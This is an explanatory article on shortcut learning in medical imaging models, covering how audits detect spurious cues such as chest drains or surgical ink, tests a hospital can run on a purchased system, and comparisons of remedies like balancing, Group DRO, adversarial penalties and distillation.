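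The researchers planted shortcuts in five datasets, three of them medical. In CheXpert, 90% of the training images with an effusion came from women and 90% of those without one came from men. Comparing the maps with outlines of the lungs suggests that the maps separated evidence of disease from evidence of sex fairly well. The lungs covered 24.1% of the image on average. They contained 39.3% of the regions most strongly linked to the disease, but only 10.0% of those most strongly linked to sex. These figures are averages over the dataset for one model, and the sex-linked regions overlapped the lungs even less within the eight patterns. The lung outlines are an imperfect reference for the disease, because an effusion lies around the lungs and part of it may fall outside the outlines.

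The researchers also tested whether the patterns could identify images that the model would get wrong. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The table shows the share of all errors that fell among the riskiest 20% of images for a vision transformer, a type of neural network. Selecting 20% of the images at random would find 20% of the errors on average.

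| Images | Planted shortcut | Errors found using the patterns | Errors found using a simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| Lymph-node tissue | Medical centre | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Skin lesions | Source collection | 40.2% | 44.2% |

The simpler score ignores the patterns and ranks an image as risky if the audited model's heat map has little in common with the reference model's, after adjusting for the attribute model's heat map. It found more errors in all three medical collections. The patterns may help people see what went wrong, but an auditor who only wants a list of doubtful images does not need them.

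The simpler score may succeed partly because it picks up disagreements between the audited model and the reference model. Each heat map explains its own model's diagnosis, so the maps are likely to differ when the two models diagnose a patient differently. An auditor who had trained the reference model could look for such disagreements directly, without making any heat maps.

Covering parts of the images gave mixed evidence that the maps had found the shortcut. The transformer's accuracy on chest X-rays differed by 36.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups. Covering the eighth of the image most strongly linked to sex reduced this gap by 7.3 points when the maps came from the patterns, but increased it by 3.2 points when they came from each individual image. Covering random regions increased it by about 20 points or more. For the lymph-node tissue, covering the regions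 linked to the medical centre increased the gap more than covering random regions did. Achara and colleagues point out that centres differ in staining and scanning, which affect the whole image, so the shortcut may not be confined to a region that can be covered.

The set of risky images also varied between training runs. When the researchers retrained the models from scratch, the new set of risky chest X-rays shared about 53% of its images with the old one. For the skin lesions and ResNet50, the overlap was about 26%.

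### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to find a shortcut without telling the system what it was. They used a familiar example, chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. They trained a simple classifier on 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They then tested the classifier on images with every combination of the two. Its accuracy was 33.3% on the combination it handled worst. For the same classifier trained on balanced data, the equivalent figure was 56.0%.

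The search for the shortcut had four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal values into many separate features, extracted 12,288 features from the X-ray network that supplied the classifier's inputs.
2. The researchers kept the 120 features that best distinguished X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
3. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be an irrelevant cue.
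4. The researchers used the features with scores of 8 or more to sort images by how strongly they showed such cues, then calculated how the X-ray network's internal values differed between the two ends of the list.

The language model gave 38 features a score of at least 8. It described one as a chest drain and others as heart monitor wires, text printed at the top of the image, and a strip of black padding at the bottom edge. A developer who suspected only drains would have missed the rest. However, the experiment does not show how much the classifier relied on each feature.

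The researchers used drain labels to calculate the known answer for this test, the direction in the internal values that separates X-rays with a drain from those without. The search produced eight directions, which together scored 0.983 on a measure of how much of the true direction they contain, where 1 means all of it. Eight directions chosen at random from the 768 available would typically score about 0.1, so the search had clearly found the drain.

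This audit had more help than a real one would. Although the language model never saw the drain labels, the fourth step used 600 images that the researchers had balanced using those labels. In the training collection, where every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, sorting the images would have been much less likely to separate the drain from the disease. The language model's general instructions also mentioned medical equipment, which pointed it towards drains. The drain labels used to check the results came from detection software, so some may be wrong.

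The result is still promising for developers because a language model can read thousands of feature descriptions faster than a radiologist can. But its scores are medical judgements, and it could mislabel a real but unfamiliar sign of disease as irrelevant. A doctor would need to check the features with high scores, and preferably a sample of those with low scores.

### Connecting the tests to harm

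These methods can produce a long list of suspicious features without showing which ones could injure a patient. In 2022 Liu and colleagues proposed the medical algorithmic audit, a procedure that starts from the clinical task. The auditors set out how staff will use the system, what errors it could make, which parts of the system or its surroundings could cause them, and what would happen to the patient. They then test for those errors by examining past mistakes, comparing subgroups and deliberately trying to make the system fail. Liu and colleagues regard the audit as a joint responsibility of the system's developers and users.

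Engineers often rank possible failures by scoring each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. The following invented scores, each from 1 to 10, compare two failures of a skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgical ink.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink beside a harmless mole leads to a biopsy | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
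| A melanoma without ink gets a low score and no biopsy | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

The false alarm is scored as three times as frequent as the missed melanoma, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it first. The missed melanoma still ranks much higher because it does more damage and is unlikely to be discovered in time. The audit team would therefore collect more photographs of melanomas without ink before working on moles with ink. The scores are rough judgements, and multiplying them makes them look more precise than they are, but writing them down lets a dermatologist and an engineer see where they disagree.

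### Tests for a hospital that can only query the product

A hospital that buys a finished system usually cannot inspect its internal values or retrain it, but it can run several useful tests by submitting images and reading the scores.

The easiest first step is to run the model on stored cases whose outcomes are known, using the threshold the hospital will use. Staff can then compare sensitivity and specificity by scanner, clinic, patient group and any visible object, such as a drain or a marker. The cases should include patients whom doctors originally cleared, because later diagnoses can reveal cancers that everyone missed. Differences between groups may have harmless causes, but they show staff what to investigate next.

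For each suspected feature, staff can then make pairs of images that differ only in that feature, preferably by taking two real photographs. These tests need relatively few patients because each patient serves as their own comparison. The number of cancers still limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If adding or removing a feature causes no new misses among *n* cancers that the system had flagged, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such misses is about 3/*n*. With 23 cancers, the number of melanomas in the ink study, the exact limit is 12%. The hospital needs about 60 cancers to lower the limit to 5%. It should also ask the vendor for numerical scores, because the labels "suspicious" and "not suspicious" don't show changes that fail to cross the threshold.

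When staff don't suspect a particular feature, they can make a rough heat map by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how the score changes. An image 224 pixels wide and high contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so each map takes 197 queries, including one for the intact image. Unlike Grad-CAM, this method measures the effect of removing part of the image. The map can still mislead if the blank squares themselves change the score, so staff should repeat the test with a different filling, such as a blurred copy of the same area. To check for reliance on brightness or sharpness, which covering small squares will not reveal, staff can adjust these slightly across the whole image, within the range that the hospital's own scanners produce.

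Staff can test a system that reads patient records by deleting entries such as antibiotic orders. If the vendor's software does not allow this, they can compare scores by timing, as Kamran and colleagues did for the sepsis model.

Clinicians should then review the errors that remain unexplained, alongside similar-looking cases that the model classified correctly. They may notice a feature that no record contains, such as a type of dressing. If they check enough features, some will seem to matter by chance. With 20 independent tests of features unrelated to the errors, at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64%. A pattern found this way needs a paired test on new patients before anyone acts on it.

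The hospital should keep its paired images and run them through the model again whenever the vendor updates it. The hospital should also create new pairs for each new scanner, because the stored images cannot show how the model responds to images from that scanner.

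## Comparisons of methods for removing shortcuts

When an audit shows that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can change the training data, the training objective or the trained model. In most comparisons of these remedies, researchers link a known feature to the disease in the training images, apply each remedy, and test the resulting models on images where the link is absent or reversed.

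| What changes | Remedy | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove the feature or crop it out | Its location in each image |
| Data | Balance the feature across diagnoses | A label for the feature on every training image |
| Objective | Lower the loss of the worst-served group | The same labels |
| Objective | Penalise dependence on an attribute | The same labels |
| Trained model | Refit the last layer | A small set of images in which the feature does not predict the diagnosis |
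| Trained model | Distil from a specialist model | A small set of images without the feature |

Changing the data is the simplest approach. Cropping out surgical ink reduced false alarms, and balancing mammograms from two countries raised the AUC within each. But cropping cannot remove a feature that affects every pixel, such as the colour differences between laboratories that stain tissue differently. Developers often use stain normalisation to give these images similar colours, but *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that the internal values of pathology models still contained distinct hospital signatures afterwards.

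### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If the *n* training cases fall into groups, and group *g* has *n*_g cases with an average loss of *L*_g, the quantity to minimise is

ordinary objective = Σ_g (*n*_g / *n*) × *L*_g

A small group has little influence on this sum. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, regardless of its size:

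worst-group objective = max_g *L*_g

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 photographs, either a cancer has a ruler beside it or a harmless mole has none. In the other 50, either a cancer has no ruler or a harmless mole has one. Model A relies mainly on the ruler and model B mainly on the lesion.

| | Ruler agrees (950) | Ruler disagrees (50) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 931 (98%) | 10 (20%) | 94.1% |
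| Model B, correct | 874 (92%) | 44 (88%) | 91.8% |
| Model A, loss | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| Model B, loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Model A has higher average accuracy and lower average loss than model B, but it gets 40 of the 50 exceptions wrong. Model B does better under the worst-group objective, with a loss of 0.30 compared with 2.00 for model A.

In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed a version of this objective for neural networks, called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). The algorithm gives each group a weight, which it multiplies at each step by exp(*ηL*_g), where *η* is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With model A's losses, equal starting weights and *η* = 0.1, the weight of the smaller group rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step. The group keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer the highest.

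The worst-group objective can fail when a large network memorises the 50 exceptions. Both groups then have a training loss near zero, and the objective no longer distinguishes a model that learned about lesions from one that learned about rulers. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stressed regularisation, such as strong penalties on large weights or stopping training early. The small number of exceptions also makes it hard to measure accuracy on them precisely. If a model gets 44 of 50 test exceptions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 76% to 94%.

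### Penalising dependence on an attribute

Another way to change the objective is to penalise a model for carrying information about the shortcut. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the internal values that the model uses for its diagnosis. The model is trained to lower

disease loss − *λ* × attribute loss

The minus sign rewards the model for making the second classifier fail, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Disentanglement methods instead divide the model's internal values into one part for the disease and another for the attribute, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

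*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from February 2026, compared these methods on three public datasets. The first has handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the shortcut was line thickness. The second has chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The third has retinal scans, where the task was to detect deposits called drusen. The researchers added a shortcut to these scans by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail.

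The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. The table gives the AUC on test images where the researchers reversed this link, so that the shortcut matched the label in only 5%. It also gives the training time for the X-rays.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
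| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Adversarial, balanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation, balanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |
| Mutual information, balanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 23 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, balanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 |

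Balancing, which here means showing the model the rare combinations more often, produced most of the improvement on the chest X-rays and took less time than ordinary training. Adding a distance-correlation penalty raised the AUC by only another 0.01, well within the variation between runs. On the retinal scans, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, and the results varied much less between runs. Penalising mutual information worked about as well without balancing, but it needed a separate network to estimate the dependence. On the digits, this raised the training time from one minute to more than eight hours.

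Balancing probably helps the distance-correlation penalty because the disease and the attribute are correlated in the unbalanced data. If effusion status and sex correspond in 95% of images, a perfect effusion detector also predicts sex with 95% accuracy, so penalizing information about sex penalizes even that detector. Balancing removes this conflict. The correlation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the mutual-information penalty did well on unbalanced data.

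Maximum mean discrepancy performed worst among the penalties. The researchers suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but a simpler reason may be that minimising it does not ensure that the two parts are independent. Their formula compares the distributions of the two parts, so two identical parts would have almost no discrepancy even though each completely determines the other.

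The benchmark also measured how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the model's representation meant for the disease. Its accuracy was 85% after ordinary training, 67% after balancing and 54% after balancing with distance correlation, where 50% is chance. The last two models had nearly the same AUC, so removing most of the remaining information about sex made little difference to the diagnoses. This is further evidence that a model can encode a shortcut without relying on it much.

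The remedies made little difference on the digits until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training images. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90%, and at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.40 to 0.50. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. A complicated remedy may therefore help little when the shortcut is weak. The experiments dealt with one known shortcut at a time and compressed each image into four numbers, two for each part, which is far fewer than most clinical networks use.

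### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers extract. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2022 that ordinary training often extracts the core feature along with the shortcut, and that the main fault is how the last layer weights them. If so, developers can keep the earlier layers and retrain only the last one on a small balanced set of images.

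In the earlier two-cue example, refitting the output layer on photographs where rulers were equally common beside cancers and harmless moles would remove the ruler's weight and leave the lesion's unchanged. For ResNet-18, a common image network, refitting a two-class output layer adjusts 513 numbers instead of about 11 million, so it takes little computing and relatively few images.

Refitting the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, which is most likely when the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly in the training data. Refitting also leaves the shortcut encoded in the earlier layers, so anyone who later retrains the last layer on unbalanced data could make the model rely on it again.

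### Distillation from a specialist model

In knowledge distillation, one model (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher). Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher on a clean fifth of the data and a student on the rest, which contained a planted shortcut. Small classifiers attached to several layers of each network made their own predictions, and the student's loss included a penalty for differing from the teacher at each of these points:

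student loss = cross-entropy + Σ (difference from the teacher at each layer)

The researchers used several layers because different shortcuts affected different layers. Adding faint noise across whole images made the network overconfident in its earliest layers, while adding a small square caused overconfidence mostly in later layers.

They tested the method on detecting collapsed lungs in 2,914 chest X-rays and malignant lesions in 1,120 skin images, and on synthetic brain scans. The planted shortcut was noise, a square in a fixed place, or a square whose position varied, and its strength ranged from 75% to 100%. The table shows the gap in sensitivity, in percentage points, between test images that followed the planted link and those that broke it. For these results, the shortcut had a strength of 95% in training and was equally common in both classes in testing.

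| Method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | X-rays, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 95.9 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 98.6 | 97.8 | 70.2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 98.2 | 94.6 | 67.3 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 50.5 |
| CutMix | 97.5 | 32.5 | 14.2 | 92.2 | 31.1 | 13.4 |
| Distillation | 37.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
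| Trained without the shortcut | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the images it got wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. CutMix replaces part of each training image with a patch from another. This can break the link between a diagnosis and a shortcut such as a square in the image, but it hardly helped when the shortcut was noise covering the whole image.

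Among the models trained on images with the shortcut, distillation had the smallest gap in every column. Boland and colleagues report that it also had the best AUC, which suggests that the gap wasn't small just because the model was equally poor on both kinds of image. Distillation still helped when the link was perfect, reducing the gap caused by the fixed square on the X-rays from 100 points after ordinary training to 7.9. Group DRO has no exceptions to use at that strength. At a strength of 75%, the differences were much smaller, and CutMix or Group DRO did slightly better than distillation on some of the moving squares.

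The comparison probably favours distillation. Its teacher had clean images, while the ordinary model had only contaminated ones, so part of the benefit may come from the extra information. The researchers used the recommended settings for the other methods instead of tuning them for these data, which could matter a lot for Group DRO because it needs regularisation.

The main drawback is the need for a clean set, about 580 of the X-rays. The researchers could make one easily because they had planted the shortcut. But these images were clean only in that they lacked the noise or the square. The X-rays of collapsed lungs could still show chest drains, and a teacher model that relied on drains could pass that reliance on to the student model.

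### Removing a hospital's signature from pathology models

Phuntsho and colleagues cite a result in which an adversarial penalty lowered the AUC for identifying the source hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. They credit it to *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), a conference paper from July, but the figures first appeared in August 2025 in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification* (Zhang and Luber, 2025).

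Researchers took 20 breast cancer slides from each of four hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79, and sampled 500 small patches per slide. A pathology model called UNI converted each patch into a list of numbers. They left UNI unchanged and trained a small network to transform its output so that the result could still be used to predict which of two types of breast cancer a patch showed, but not which hospital the patch came from. They also tried two other methods.

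| Method | AUC for the hospital | AUC for the disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Distorting colours | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Aligning the hospitals' features statistically | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Adversarial training | 0.579 | 0.961 |

Statistical alignment removed the disease signal as well as the hospital signature. Adversarial training was far more selective, and it gave similar results for UNI on lung cancer. It removed the hospital signature less completely from some other models. For Phikon-v2, which had the strongest signature, the AUC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.992 to 0.763, still well above chance.

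Information about the disease may have survived the adversarial training partly because the patches were easy to classify. Zhang and Luber kept only those that another pathology model had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, about a tenth of the original sample. They also do not say whether they trained a new classifier to identify the hospital after the adversarial training. A model can be trained to defeat one classifier and still contain information that another could find, as happened when linear probes missed the background in photographs of birds.

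More importantly, the experiment measured the encoding of UNI's hospital signature but did not test whether the signature had caused any wrong diagnoses or whether removing it prevented them. The abstract claims particular benefits at unseen hospitals, but the reported experiments used slides from the same hospitals for training and testing.

### When the attribute carries real information

An attribute such as age, sex or clinic can provide real information about risk. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that forcing a model to ignore one may remove a shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both.

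Suppose that 10% of older patients' lesions and 2% of younger patients' lesions are melanomas, and that 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles look malignant in both groups. A malignant-looking lesion then has a 31% chance of being a melanoma in an older patient and an 8% chance in a younger one. A model that could not use age would give both patients the same probability, which would be 20% if the groups were equally large. If the clinic biopsied only lesions with a probability above 25%, the older patient would not get a biopsy because the developers had removed age from the model.

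Under a causal approach, developers should decide which links between an attribute and a diagnosis to remove by asking how each one arises. Ageing raises the risk of melanoma, so that link will hold at other hospitals. A camera does not affect whether a mole is cancerous and predicts cancer only because of how patients reached the clinic that owns it, so the link can disappear when referrals change. Developers can test a link by imagining that only the attribute changes. A second photograph of the same mole with a different camera should get the same diagnosis, but a patient cannot become 30 years older without a change in risk.

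Phuntsho and colleagues describe ScanGen, a method that uses tissue samples scanned by several machines and trains the model to represent scans of the same sample similarly. Since the tissue is identical, any difference between the scans must be irrelevant to the diagnosis. ScanGen reduced the scanner's influence without lowering accuracy, as the variation in predictions between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121 and the AUC for EGFR mutations rose from 0.738 to 0.768.

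Victor Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that the right form of independence penalty depends on the causal structure. When the disease shapes the image, as a tumour does, the model's score should be independent of the camera among patients with the same diagnosis, not among all patients together. A perfect cancer detector meets this condition even if one clinic's camera photographs far more cancers. It would not meet a requirement of independence across all patients, because its average score would be higher for that camera.

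Developers can then add legitimate information back separately:

log-odds of disease = log-odds before the image + evidence from the image

The first term can depend on age and the local rate of disease, and a new hospital can replace it with its own figures. The second should depend only on what the image shows. Separating the terms answers the objection when age changes the risk of a disease but not its appearance. It works less well when age changes both, as it may with tumours hidden by dense breast tissue, because the same image feature then means different things in different patients.

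Deciding how much of the link between a disease and an attribute to keep requires knowing what causes the link, so the images alone are not enough. In the benchmark of disentanglement methods, the researchers assumed that a third factor links the two and that neither affects the other. This is nearly true for a filter that the researchers added themselves. A clinic is harder to classify, because it may have both a distinctive scanner and patients who are more seriously ill for reasons that no record explains.

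### Whether corrections last at another hospital

Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared these methods in a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, using chest X-rays from several countries and images of skin and eyes. They found that models used demographic shortcuts, and that existing methods could reduce the resulting performance gaps between groups on data similar to the training data. But models with small gaps at the original hospital often had larger gaps elsewhere. The models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

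A correction that compensates for conditions at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose a model scores women too low at one hospital, and developers offset this by making it raise the score whenever it detects that a patient is a woman. At a second hospital, where women's scores were never too low, the same correction produces false alarms. A model that cannot detect a patient's sex cannot make this adjustment, which may explain why weak encoding of demographic attributes was a better guide to fairness at new hospitals than a small gap between groups at the original one.

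Later work on pathology also suggests that corrections only partly work. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models it tested, and correcting them after training reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports that classifiers trained at one hospital often do worse at another. It proposes an objective that makes features from different hospitals more alike. One version uses unlabelled images from the new hospital, and another needs none.

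Boland and colleagues tested their models on outside data, including X-rays from a different institution. They report that distillation often performed nearly as well as training without the planted shortcut. This is encouraging evidence that the student model had learned features that work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how distillation handles the shortcuts in real hospital data, because the noise and squares existed only in the researchers' copies of the images.

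### Missing labels and missing test cases

Balancing, Group DRO and the attribute penalties require someone to have recorded the shortcut for each training image. Hospitals usually record sex and age, and often the scanner, but rarely whether a ruler or a chest drain is visible. Boland and colleagues consider complete labelling impractical across hospitals because there are many possible shortcuts and institutions keep records differently.

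Some methods try to do without these labels. Just Train Twice trains a second model with more weight on the images the first model got wrong, treating them as likely exceptions to the shortcut. But some of these images may be ambiguous or wrongly diagnosed, and giving those more weight could make the second model worse. Other methods direct the model towards the disease instead of away from the shortcut. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of preliminary training, one of which uses outlines of the lesions. It reports that all three shifted the model's attention towards lesions and that pairing images with medical text worked best. However, outlines take experts time to draw, and a model that attends to the right area may still use the wrong feature within it.

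Testing whether a method has removed a shortcut requires a test set in which the shortcut is broken, even if the method trains without shortcut labels. In the February 2026 benchmark, ordinary training and nearly every remedy had an AUC of 0.99 on the original retinal scans, none of which contained the added filter. The AUC of ordinary training dropped to 0.74 only when the researchers put the filter on the wrong images. Developers also need such images to choose settings like *λ*, because a penalty that is too weak leaves the shortcut in place and one that is too strong makes the diagnosis less accurate.

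Collecting cancers without the shortcut can take far more patients than training the model did. If 95% of cancers in a collection have the shortcut, finding 100 without it requires about 2,000 cancers. In the American mammography data, 0.9% of screening exams showed cancer, so finding 2,000 cancers would take about 220,000 exams. If the shortcut is a ruler or surgical ink, staff can avoid this search by photographing the same lesion with and without it. If the shortcut is the scanner, they would have to image the same patient twice, which for a mammogram means a second dose of radiation.
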